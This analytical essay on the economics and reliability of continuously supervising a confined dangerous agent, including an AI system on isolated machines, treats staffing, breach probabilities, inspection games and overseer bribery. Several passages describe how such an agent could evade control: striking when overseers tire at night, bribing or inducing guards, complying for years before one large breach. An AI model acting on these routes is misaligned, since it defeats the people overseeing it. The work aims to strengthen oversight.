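# The cost of controlling a dangerous agent by continuous human supervision

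## What the argument says and what it assumes

Under continuous human supervision, people watch a dangerous agent in round-the-clock shifts and stop it when it tries something forbidden. Prisons work partly this way, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. One objection is that this method costs too much and fails too easily, because supervisors get tired, may change sides, and need replacing for as long as the danger lasts.

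Suppose a company runs a capable AI system on isolated machines. The system does useful work, but its developers have good reason to think it would cause serious damage if it could act freely, so a person must approve every action that would have effects outside those machines. Someone is on duty at all times, in three eight-hour shifts a day. A week has 168 hours, so filling this one post takes a little over four people working forty hours each, not counting cover for illness and holidays. Software does not age, and nobody at the company can say when the system will stop being dangerous, so the company has to plan to staff the post indefinitely.

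The AI system here is a confined agent, meaning a person or AI system that is kept under restrictions and would do harm without them. An overseer is a person whose job is to watch the confined agent and stop forbidden actions. Supervision is continuous when control works only while some overseer is on duty and doing the job. A locked steel door, by contrast, holds whether or not anyone is watching. A breach occurs when the confined agent gets past the restrictions. An inducement is anything that wins an overseer's help, including money, favours, affection and threats; bribery is the paid form.

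With those terms the argument runs as follows:

1. An overseer must be on duty at every hour, because the restrictions hold only while somebody applies them.
2. Overseers tire. Attention falls during a watch, and skill and care may fade over months.
3. Inducements can bring an overseer over to the confined agent's side.
4. The task has no end date, so the institution must go on finding and paying new overseers.
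5. A single breach may do harm that nobody can undo.
6. Therefore the expected cost of continuous supervision is high, and it grows with time.

"Expected cost" here means the cost of supervision plus the probability of a breach times the harm it would cause. The conclusion does not follow from the premises by logic alone. Whether the cost is "high" depends on wages, the probability of a breach and the cost of the alternatives, and the premises contain no numbers. "Grows with time" could mean only that total spending on supervision accumulates, which is true of any ongoing expense. The more interesting claim is that each year of supervision costs more, or carries more risk, than the year before. That requires some condition to worsen over time, which the premises do not guarantee. It is plausible, for example, that the overseers grow careless, the agent learns, or the institution loses interest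 and cuts the budget.

### Control and oversight

People use the word "oversight" for two different jobs, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates by timing and purpose. Control acts before or during an action to prevent a failure. Oversight mostly reviews actions afterwards, or works at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. A clerk who must approve a payment before it goes out exercises control, while an auditor who later reads the payment log exercises oversight. The distinction can depend on how the system is described. In the paper's example, a manager can describe a factory line with a quality inspector at the end either as one system with a human control inside it or as an automated line with oversight attached. The paper also allows for "active oversight", in which a person monitors in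 real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong.

In this vocabulary, the overseer at the company's desk exercises control, despite the job title. The distinction matters because of the fifth premise. Review after the event helps when somebody can reverse the damage, as a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about rollbacks, which need a defined safe state to return to. For an agent that takes irreversible actions, there may be no such state. So if a breach could be irreversible, the Friday auditor cannot replace the night shift, and the case for paying someone to watch at every hour is stronger. The auditor can still help by reviewing the control system itself, as Manheim and Homewood recommend. Before anything gets out, such a review could find that an overseer has stopped reading the requests.

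### Published versions of the argument

None of the works discussed here puts all the parts together. Most of them take up one or two.

Fatigue has received the fullest recent treatment, in Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Over a longer period, they also lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. The paper is mostly about ordinary commercial agents, such as coding assistants, and its concern is that they make mistakes, so it supports the second premise but does not address the third. It still favors human oversight, and recommends staff rotation, training in the signs of fatigue, and interfaces that slow people down at important moments.

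The most vivid statement of the inducement premise is Chris Said's blog post *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023). It compares a confined AI to the Mexican drug lord El Chapo, who ran his cartel from inside a prison, bribed "nearly everyone" there and eventually escaped. Said offers the story as proof that such things can happen, but admits not knowing how likely they are with AI. El Chapo was later moved to a maximum-security prison in Colorado, where he was still held when Said wrote, and Said recommends security at least that strong for AI. The example therefore supports good supervision more than it supports giving up on supervision.

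*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also lists human guards among the weak points of AI confinement. It cites, among other evidence, a role-playing exercise in which a person of ordinary intelligence often persuaded gatekeepers to grant release by argument alone. The exercise is weak evidence about trained staff guarding something they fear, because its outcome posed no real danger.

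What exactly goes wrong in a tired overseer, and what in a bribed one? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective only if four conditions are met together:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference (a stop button that works);
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what to do about it;
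- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Fatigue weakens an overseer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Inducement changes only the overseer's intentions. A bribed overseer may be wide awake, well informed and fully able to use the stop button, so longer breaks and better screens do little about bribery. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, though satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

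Hardly anyone argues for the staffing premise, perhaps because it seems too obvious. *Prisons and Guards*, a 2005 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, gives an example. Inmates at an Iowa prison escaped over a section of wall where the guard tower was empty because of budget cuts, according to a Corrections Department spokesman. An alarm wire also failed to stop them, so it is unclear whether a guard would have. But the case does show how the expense of guards can lead to a weakness, since a prison that runs short of money may leave a tower unstaffed.

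The premise that the task has no end comes mainly from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, from motivational control, which shapes what it is disposed to do. Guards, isolated machines and off switches are forms of capability control. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such methods are "at best temporary safety measures" for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

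### What depends on the agent being clever

Much of the argument does not depend on the agent's intelligence. A chemical store whose pumps need checking every hour also needs a night shift, and the people on that shift also get bored. If the chemicals stay poisonous for centuries, the task has no practical end, and a leak into the groundwater may be as irreversible as an escape. Four of the five premises can therefore hold for any lasting hazard that people have to monitor. They can also fail for a very clever agent. A human prisoner may be cunning, but sentences end and prisoners die, so the fourth premise is strictly false for prisoners, even though supervision may last thirty years.

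Inducement is the exception, because somebody has to make the offer. A drum of waste cannot do that, but a thief who wants the drum can befriend a guard, so even an inert hazard needs honest overseers if anyone outside has a use for it. A confined agent would itself gain from a breach, and its overseers deal with it every day.

The agent's intelligence makes the other premises harsher too. A pump is no more likely to fail when the watchman dozes off, but an adaptive agent may respond to how well people are watching, and it can learn from failed attempts. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies two ideas from criminology to 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules. The first is that guardianship depends on capability and not just presence, so a full rota is weak evidence of effective supervision. The second is displacement, which means that offenders look for another route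 when guards block one. In one incident, a human guardian succeeded when a software maintainer refused to accept malicious code. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that disclosure determined which incidents they could study. The cases make both ideas plausible for AI agents but leave open how often human guardians succeed.

### Expensive, fragile, or bound to fail

Three claims often travel together under the heading of this argument, and they need different support.

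The most modest of these claims is that supervision is expensive. Expensive supervision can still be effective, since a guard force could cost a fortune and never lose a prisoner. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the same distinction. It says that even where effective oversight of an AI agent is possible, it can impose significant costs and undercut the reason for having an autonomous agent. Expense alone is a weak objection to supervision if a breach would be worse. *Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security*, a study of how law enforces safety rules, treats the cost of monitoring as relevant to the best mix of safeguards but not decisive.

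Supervision is fragile when ordinary lapses are enough to let a breach through, and it can be fragile whether it takes few resources or many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which AI agents act faster than their reviewers can follow and scrutiny becomes superficial. This can go on long before a failure gets through, so a year without incidents is poor evidence that anyone was really checking. More checking doesn't always help either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. In that model, requests beyond the reviewer's capacity make the system less safe because they use up attention that the dangerous request will need.

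Spending more on supervision can still make it somewhat less fragile. Kofman and Lawarrée show in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* that an employer can deter a supervisor from colluding with the person being supervised by adding a second supervisor, so that the two check each other, though paying both may cost too much. Anyone who objects that supervision is both expensive and fragile should therefore say what level of spending they have in mind.

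The claim that supervision must fail is much stronger. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy likens lasting control of a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. He argues that people can keep up for a while but not indefinitely, and that with an existential risk they get no second chance. The five premises do not establish this claim. A breach becomes all but certain in the long run if its chance never drops below some fixed level, but not if the chance keeps shrinking fast enough. And a company that needs to confine a system for ten years, until it finds a better safeguard, does not need supervision to work forever.

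Yampolskiy also builds his case on a deliberately hard example, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier versions of the problem for later work. The same paper quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky was defending the search for an AI with good motives, but the same logic applies to supervision. Manheim and Homewood's position seems more defensible. They are hopeful about supervising limited, well-understood systems and doubtful about supervising many future autonomous ones, and they put the burden on developers to show that supervision is enough in the case at hand.

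### What could count as evidence

The staffing premise is the easiest to check, since prisons and other institutions keep payrolls and records of unfilled posts. Evidence on fatigue comes from laboratory experiments in which people watch for rare signals and miss more of them as the hours pass, and from studies of what people approve when an AI agent asks for permission. The agent studies are closer to the company's situation, but most of the agents in them are not trying to deceive the people who review their requests.

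Inducement is harder to observe. Court cases against prison staff include only the staff who got caught. Economic models can predict what it should cost to keep an overseer honest. Laboratory bribery games let an experimenter see every offer and refusal, but the stakes are small and the participants are student volunteers. For the premise that the task never ends, the useful sources are histories of prisoners whom states guarded for decades and the rules for nuclear waste, for which regulators had to decide how many years of guarding they were willing to count on.

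No one can test by experiment whether an escape is irreversible, though records of recaptured prisoners offer a little evidence. For an AI system, it depends on what the system could do in its first hours of freedom and whether anyone could shut down every copy afterwards. The conclusion about expected cost also depends on the number of years in which overseers watched and nothing escaped. Those years are less well documented than escapes, which lead to news reports and official inquiries, because an uneventful shift leaves at most a line in a logbook.

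## Economic models of the cost of watching

A post that somebody must fill at every hour requires 8,760 hours of work a year. If each overseer works 1,700 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, the post needs about 5.2 people. The 1,700-hour figure is a middling assumption. OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour institute, show that the average worker, including part-timers, worked 1,822 hours in the United States, 1,705 in Canada and 1,396 in Germany in 2016.

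Prison administrators use leave and training records to calculate how many full-time staff they need to keep one post filled around the clock, and call the result a relief factor. ASCA (2014), an association of American prison administrators, found that Nevada's major prisons needed a factor of 5.10, while the state was using 4.80. *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024), a study for Virginia by the consultancy CGL Companies, calculated a factor of 6.30, while the state's prison department was using 5.19. The difference amounted to 1,353 extra staff across the system. A factor of 6.30 implies that an officer with 2,087 paid hours a year spends about 1,390 of them on post.

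Some of the missing hours are leave, which averaged 376 hours a year for ordinary officers. Turnover adds to them, because a new recruit in Virginia is paid for about 840 hours before filling a post, 200 of them spent waiting for a place at the training academy. So when officers quit, each post needs more people. About 27% of Virginia's security positions were vacant in 2023, which CGL Companies blames on failures to hire, train and keep staff, not on a lack of funding. The remaining officers work extra hours, burn out and leave. This is one way the cost of supervision could rise each year. The rise is at least partly reversible, since the state could shorten the wait for the academy or give laundry and property duties to other employees.

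### The price of a post with no end date

Suppose one post costs $1 million a year, enough for five or six people at $160,000 to $190,000 each, including overheads. Economists convert an endless series of such payments into a present value, the sum that would cover them all if somebody invested it today. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, that sum is $1 million / 0.03, or about $33 million, which yields $1 million a year without shrinking. Payments after the first hundred years account for less than $2 million of it, so with ordinary discounting the lack of an end date adds little to the cost.

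The estimated cost depends heavily on the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British public projects, uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125. At these rates, the present cost of staffing the post for 125 years is about $30 million. In June 2026 an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended lower rates, starting at 3%, and a special rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and some counter-terrorism measures. Guarding a very dangerous agent might qualify for the special rate, which would raise the present cost to about $64 million. However, the lower rate also gives more weight to the future harm that the guards prevent, so the higher figure is not an argument against hiring them. For effects beyond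 125 years, Freeman and Groom would drop standard discount rates and analyse the welfare of future people explicitly.

Wage growth affects the present value as much as the discount rate does. Overseers' pay will probably rise with everyone else's. If it grows by 1.5% a year in real terms, the present value at a 3% discount rate is $1 million / (0.03 − 0.015), or about $67 million. The yearly cost then doubles roughly every 47 years, even if the overseers never get worse at the job.

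### The chance of a breach over many years

The other part of the expected cost is the harm from a breach, weighted by its probability. Let h be the hazard rate, the probability of a breach in a given period if none has happened before it. The overseers get through one period with probability 1 − h, through two with probability (1 − h)², and through n with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The probability of at least one breach in n periods is therefore

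1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If the chance of a breach is 1% a year, it is about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. With three shifts a day, or 1,095 a year, keeping to that yearly rate means allowing no more than about one breach in 109,000 shifts. If the overseers allow one in every 10,000 shifts, the yearly chance rises to about 10%, and a breach within the century is almost certain.

An institution would struggle to show that it meets the 1% standard. Even if the true breach rate were 26% a year, about one institution in twenty would get through ten years without a breach. Ruling out rates above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a breach, or ten such years at each of thirty similar institutions.

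Failure is not inevitable if the hazard rate falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1% a year for the first decade, 0.5% for the next, and goes on halving every ten years. The chance of ever having a breach, however long the supervision lasts, is then only about 18%. More generally, if the hazard rates of all future periods add up to a finite number, and no single period makes a breach certain, there is some chance that the agent never gets out. If the sum is infinite, a breach will eventually happen with probability 1.

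Since 1 − h is at most e^(−h) for any hazard rate h, the probability of getting through every period without a breach is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazard rates, which is zero when the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the rates after some date add up to less than 1. The chance of a breach after that date cannot exceed their total, so some chance of lasting safety remains.

Even if the hazard rate shrinks towards zero, a breach is still certain eventually if the rate falls too slowly. The last row of this table shows an example, in which the rate starts at 1%.

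| Yearly hazard rate | Breach within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 1/100, then 1/101, 1/102 and so on | 9% | 50% | 100% |

Institutions can lower the hazard rate of human supervision by learning from near misses and replacing bad locks. But each new overseer is about as prone to boredom and temptation as the last, which suggests a floor. A system that depends on people staying alert probably cannot halve its hazard rate every decade for centuries unless something other than people takes over more of the work. For a task of ten or twenty years, the starting rate matters most.

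Differences in hazard rates between institutions also reduce the share that suffer a breach. Suppose half of all institutions have an annual hazard rate of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, and nobody can tell which is which. After a century, 47% of them will have had a breach, compared with 63% if all had the average rate of 1%. Of those that have not, about 86% have the lower rate. A long clean record is therefore some reason to expect a lower rate in future, even if nobody has improved anything.

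If a breach would do harm worth H, and the hazard rate h and discount rate r are constant, the present value of the expected harm is H × h / (h + r). With H at $1 billion, h at 1% and r at 3%, this is $250 million, far more than the $33 million cost of the post. A second post would cost another $33 million and, if it halved the hazard rate, would cut the expected harm by about $107 million. It might not halve the rate, because two overseers may fail for the same reason.

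### The inspection game

The formulas above take the hazard rate as given, but a confined agent may respond to how closely people watch it. Game theorists study such responses with the inspection game, in which one party chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check.

Let g be what the agent gains from a violation that nobody watches, and f what it loses if an overseer catches it. Obeying the rules brings it nothing either way. If overseers watch with probability q, a violation is worth (1 − q)g − qf to the agent on average. This falls to zero when

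q = g / (g + f),

and any more watching makes obedience the better choice. Take g = 100. If the agent would lose 900 when caught, watching 10% of the time just deters it. If it would lose only 25, the figure is 80%, and if it would lose nothing, 100%. An agent with nothing left to lose must therefore be under watch constantly, and giving it something to lose makes supervision cheaper. In staffing terms, 80% of a year's hours is work for about four people and 10% is work for half a person, provided the checks are unpredictable and catch whatever is going on.

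Ticket inspection on public transport is a practical example. A passenger who dodges saves the fare, and Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives that inspectors should check a passenger with probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. The actual figures for Munich roughly matched this. But the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although under the model fines should have covered the expense. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start checking, which would make the average frequency of checks irrelevant to them.

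Severe punishment can also leave nothing to deter further offences. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that if the penalty for a minor assault is death, the law offers no further deterrent to murder. Similarly, if a prisoner loses every privilege after a first offence, f in the formula drops to zero, and the institution needs somebody at the door all day. Graded penalties keep f above zero because some further punishment is always available.

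If the agent always obeys, checking looks like a waste of money, and the institution is tempted to stop. If the institution stops, the agent has an incentive to misbehave. When neither side can see the other's choice in advance, the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is one in which both act at random, so some violations continue. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, concluded that a larger penalty therefore changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats this result as the central paradox of the inspection game. The result depends on what the inspector stands to gain. In the version in Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang's *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector collects the fine, and a larger fine reduces violations.

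An institution can escape the cycle by committing in advance to how it will supervise. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the arms-control example that Avenhaus works through, the inspected state then obeys the rules. For the company with the confined AI system, this is an argument for fixing the rota in advance, so that nobody can cut the night shift after five years without an incident.

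### Agents that do not fit the model

The 10% figure assumes that an overseer who is watching always notices a violation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues add a probability λ that an inspection catches a violation in progress, which raises the required frequency of watching to g / (λ(g + f)). If λ is one half, the agent with 900 to lose needs watching 20% of the time instead of 10%, which is still a small share. For the agent with 25 to lose, the required frequency at λ = 0.75 is 107%, so even constant watching fails to deter it. Deterrence is possible only if λ is at least g / (g + f), which is 80% for this agent. Tired overseers do the most damage in such cases. If they catch 90% of violations in the afternoon but only 60% at four in the morning, an agent that knows this will wait for the night.

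When f is zero, the agent has a reason to try unless detection is perfect. The overseers can block its attempts but not deter them, and the breach formula applies to attempts as it does to years. If they stop 99 attempts in 100 and the agent loses nothing by failing, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Stigler applies the same formula to a criminal who risks capture at every offence, and concludes that the criminal does better with a few large offences than with many small ones. A confined agent that does have something to lose might reason the same way and behave well for years.

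The model also assumes that the agent knows the odds and weighs them correctly. Kolokoltsov and colleagues relax this assumption by modelling a large population whose members copy whatever seems to have worked for others. The same threshold then determines whether rule-breaking spreads or dies out, but people learn it from experience, so some of them break the rules first. A transport company can tolerate these violations, but the result is much less reassuring when there is only one agent and its first successful violation may be irreversible. An agent that overestimates its chances will also break the rules in cases where the formula predicts compliance.

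It is also unclear what an AI system has to lose. A prisoner usually values visits, a better cell and a release date. An AI system may care about being allowed to continue its work, or about nothing its overseers control, and they may be unable to tell which. Whatever the system values, modest privileges hardly help if the gain from escape is very large. With g at 1,000,000 and f at 900, overseers must watch the agent more than 99.9% of the time.

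### Why employers watch more than the theory predicts

If a large penalty can replace frequent checks, the cheapest policy would seem to be a very large penalty with very few checks. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard example. A fine of $4,000 with a 25% chance of detection costs an offender $1,000 on average. So does a fine of $10,000 with a 10% chance, which needs far fewer inspectors to enforce. If offenders care only about the average, the authorities should keep raising the fine and cutting the checks until the fine reaches its maximum.

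Employers are freer than governments to use large penalties instead of monitoring, and *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) asks whether they do. In the model, each worker deposits a bond, which the firm keeps if it catches the worker shirking. Ordinary management will expose some shirkers even if the firm spends nothing on monitoring. If that happens 1% of the time, a bond worth 100 times the gain from shirking is enough to keep everybody honest, and the firm does best to spend nothing on monitoring.

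Real firms spend heavily on monitoring. In 1983 about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Businesses were spending some $12 billion a year on security, and Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. Companies checked every expense claim, although in theory they should have checked only a few and punished cheats severely. Dickens and colleagues acknowledge that some of this supervision also helps to organise the work, but they doubt that this explains all of it. Employees still stole an estimated $15 billion to $56 billion a year. The paper also describes the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, which had to close because sleeping in the control room was so widespread. The owners expected to be without the plant for more than 20 months and to spend about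 $14 million a month on replacement power.

So why don't firms rely on large bonds? Dickens and colleagues go through the candidates:

- Workers may fear losing the bond through a false accusation. The paper doubts that this explains much, because a firm with even one reasonably accurate test could still use it rarely and demand a large bond.
- Workers may not have the cash. But then firms would take whatever workers could pay, or start them on no wages, and they seldom do either.
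- A firm could accuse an honest worker in order to keep the bond. If this were the main obstacle, large firms with reputations to protect should be able to pay less than small ones, and they pay more.
- Courts refuse to enforce contract penalties that go far beyond the damage done. The authors find this plausible, though they note how few labour disputes have turned on it.
- Harsh penalties strike people as unfair. Managers are reluctant to impose them, and honest workers resent the distrust. The authors suspect that this matters most.

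The last two apply fairly well to custody. Law and decency limit what a prison may do to an inmate, so f has an upper limit and the prison has to rely more on guards. False accusations may matter more in a prison than in an office, because an agent that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to obey.

The puzzle applies to the overseers too, since they are employees who can fall asleep or steal. An employer cannot easily demand a large bond from them, but courts generally allow it to fire them. Dismissal is a much heavier penalty when the job pays more than the person could earn elsewhere. Dickens and colleagues argue that the same limits on bonds that explain the monitoring could also explain why some firms pay such a premium.

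## Economic models of bribing the overseer

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, modeled how the threat of dismissal can deter police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. An enforcer in their model stays honest if the expected loss from dismissal, given the chance of getting caught, exceeds the value of the bribe. The model gives the smallest wage premium, or pay above what the enforcer could earn elsewhere, that meets this condition.

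### The no-bribe condition

Take a single period. Let w be the overseer's pay, v the pay available elsewhere, b the bribe, and q the chance that the employer detects the bribe and dismisses the overseer. (In the inspection game, q was the frequency of watching.) An honest overseer receives w. A corrupt one who goes undetected receives w + b, and one who gets caught loses both the job and the bribe and earns v somewhere else. Honesty pays at least as well if

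w ≥ (1 − q)(w + b) + qv,

which rearranges to

w − v ≥ b(1 − q)/q.

*Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT teaching slides by the economist Ben Olken, gives the same condition. With a $50,000 bribe and a 10% chance of detection, the overseer needs a premium of $450,000. Better detection can replace much of this pay. The premium falls to $50,000 at q = 50% and to about $5,600 at q = 90%. If a caught overseer could keep the bribe, the premium would have to be b/q, or $500,000 at q = 10%.

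The q in the formula is the chance of detection followed by punishment, and it is easy to overestimate because even inspecting every site does not bring it to 100%. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and the share of road spending that went missing fell only from 28% to 19%. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft.

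The lecture also covers Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of Buenos Aires hospitals during a 1996 anti-corruption drive. The prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15% when checks were most intense. Higher pay for purchasing officers was associated with significantly lower prices only after the checks eased. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that an ordinary salary is enough to deter corruption when detection is almost certain, but that no salary is high enough when nobody checks.

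### Pensions and entry bonds

In Becker and Stigler's model, which covers a whole career, the employer pays the full $450,000 premium only in the overseer's last year. Paying it every year would make almost any guard force unaffordable. In the last year the overseer has no future pay to lose, so the one-period condition applies in full. A year earlier, dismissal would also cost the overseer that final $450,000, so a much smaller premium is enough. With a discount rate r, the premium in every year before the last is the final premium times r/(1 + r), or about $13,100 at 3%. The one-period formula therefore gives the total that an overseer must stand to lose at any moment.

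The large final payment works as a pension that the overseer forfeits if caught. When the overseer starts work, the premiums and the pension together have a present value of $450,000, however long the career. Becker and Stigler propose that the employer recover this by charging an entry bond of the same amount. In effect, the overseer deposits $450,000, earns interest on it while employed, and gets it back on retiring with a clean record. The employer then pays no more than the market wage overall.

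Few guards could post a $450,000 bond. If a recruit can put up $30,000, the employer must fund the other $420,000. The employer might also fire honest guards to keep their bonds. Dickens and colleagues argue that sending forfeited bonds to a charity would not solve this, because the employer could still threaten workers with forfeiture to make them work harder or accept lower pay.

Pensions are more practical, since many public employees already have them. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the same reasoning to state and local police in the United States. They also describe public pension funds there as badly underfunded. An officer who doubts that the pension will be paid has less to lose.

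### When release is worth a fortune

Models of law enforcement usually deal with offenders who want to avoid a fine, and nobody pays a bribe larger than the fine. In a numerical example from *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001), offenders who face a $10,000 fine pay bribes of $7,000 instead, so bribery weakens the penalty but does not remove it. A confined agent would be bribing the overseer to release it, so its offer would be limited only by how much it values release and how much it can pay.

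*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models how the possibility of bribery affects the wage an employer must pay a monitor. If the monitor and the agent cannot make deals, the employer does not need to pay a premium. If they can, the premium must rise to the agent's gain from the offence divided by the probability that a bribed monitor is caught, assuming a caught monitor keeps the bribe.

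If release is worth $10 million to an agent that can pay, and the chance of detection is 10%, the no-bribe condition requires a stake of $90 million for each overseer. Hardly any overseer could post that bond, so the employer would have to fund the stake itself. Before any pension, the yearly premiums would come to $2.6 million per overseer, or nearly $14 million for the 5.2 people who fill one post, which otherwise costs about $1 million. The employer must provide the stake for every overseer in every period because it does not know who will get the offer, while the agent has to bribe only one person once. Raising the chance of detection to 90% reduces the stake to $1.1 million, so an employer in this position should spend on detection first.

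An escape is easier to notice than a smuggled phone, so q, the probability of detection, is higher. But the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an overseer who can leave the country with the money before anyone notices.

The agent also has a problem, because no court enforces corrupt deals. Polinsky and Shavell mention that an official might take a bribe and then demand more by threatening to report the offence anyway. A prisoner with partners outside can pay a guard in advance, but an AI system on isolated machines probably has to promise payment after its release, and the overseer cannot hold it to that promise. That could make its cash offers nearly worthless, though it might still have other inducements. Ortner and Chassang assume that both sides keep every bargain, which is close to the worst case for the employer.

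"Making Corruption Harder" proposes paying overseers different premiums, at random and in secret. Suppose an offence is worth $50,000 to the agent, a truthful report would cost the agent $100,000, and an overseer who takes a bribe has a 10% chance of being caught and losing the premium. A uniform premium would have to be $500,000 to prevent bribery. The employer could instead pay $500,000 to half the overseers and nothing extra to the rest. A small bribe would then have a 50% chance of being refused and reported, and a bribe large enough to persuade any overseer would use up the agent's whole gain. This reduces the average premium to $250,000, and the best possible lottery reduces it to about $153,000. New York police did something similar in Operation Ampscam, in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

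Secret, random pay for overseers works only if being reported would harm the agent more than the offence would benefit it, and the saving vanishes as the harm and the benefit approach each other. An agent that values freedom above anything its keepers can take away would keep offering bribes. An overseer could also break the secrecy by showing the agent a payslip. If overseers already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes, random pay can make matters worse.

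In Ortner and Chassang's account, agents and their monitors typically deal honestly in the short run and collude in the long run, because agents need time to discover that their monitors will take bribes. If they are right, several early years without collusion are weak evidence about the later risk of it, which may rise even if the overseers' characters stay the same.

### Staff rotation and the two-person rule

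An agent needs time to find out which overseers might accept a bribe and to win their trust. Staff rotation, the regular replacement or reassignment of overseers, gives the agent less time to do this, and experimenters have measured its effect in bribery games. Rotation also puts more people in contact with the agent.

Suppose that a post needs five overseers and the institution replaces all five every six months, so that 200 people hold the job over twenty years. Suppose also that any one overseer can release the agent, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being corruptible, meaning willing to accept what the agent can offer. The chance that at least one of the 200 is corruptible is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. For five people who stay all twenty years, it is 5% if long service changes nobody. The five would be as risky as the 200 only if each had about a 33% chance of becoming corruptible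 during those years. Whether that is realistic depends on the agent and how much the overseers talk to it. These figures somewhat overstate the danger of rotation, because the agent has only six months to find a corruptible overseer and might first approach somebody who reports it.

Rotation also makes it more expensive to deter bribery with pensions. If overseers leave the employer after six months and nobody posts a bond, the employer has to fund a new $450,000 stake for each of the 200 overseers, or $90 million before discounting. For five overseers who stay, it would have to fund $2.25 million. Rotating overseers between posts at the same employer avoids most of the extra cost, because their pensions remain at risk wherever they work.

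Under a two-person rule, two overseers must both act before a restriction is lifted. If each overseer has a 1% chance of being corruptible, the chance that both members of a given pair are corruptible is one in 10,000. With 100 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair has two corruptible members is about 1%, compared with 87% when any one of the 200 overseers can release the agent. Most of this gain depends on the assumption that one partner's corruptibility is independent of the other's. The table shows the results without that assumption.

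| Arrangement for 200 overseers, 1% of them corruptible on average | Chance that some overseer or pair could release the agent |
|---|---|
| Any one overseer can act alone | 87% |
| 100 fixed pairs, partners independent | 1% |
| 100 fixed pairs, 10% of corruptible overseers' partners also corruptible | 10% |
| 100 fixed pairs, 50% of those partners also corruptible | 39% |
| Any two overseers may eventually work together | 60% |

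Partners might both be disloyal because one recruits the other, or because they share a grievance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) recounts how two Sikh bodyguards conspired to assassinate the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, after her violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. One was a long-serving favourite and the other had only recently joined, so relying on either familiar guards or new ones would not have protected her. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared reason defeats several checks at once. Threats can do the same, and no wage premium protects against them. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers together could open, but in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and got away with £26 million.

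The last row of the table shows the risk of combining the two remedies carelessly. Fixed pairs have years to sound each other out. Constant reshuffling prevents that, but it may also let any two corruptible people among the 200 eventually share a shift, so the danger is no longer confined to 100 particular pairs. Reshuffling can still help if it is random and nobody learns the rota in advance. Two given people would then share a two-person shift once in 19,900 shifts on average, a probability of about 5% a year, and they would have to recognise the opportunity within eight hours.

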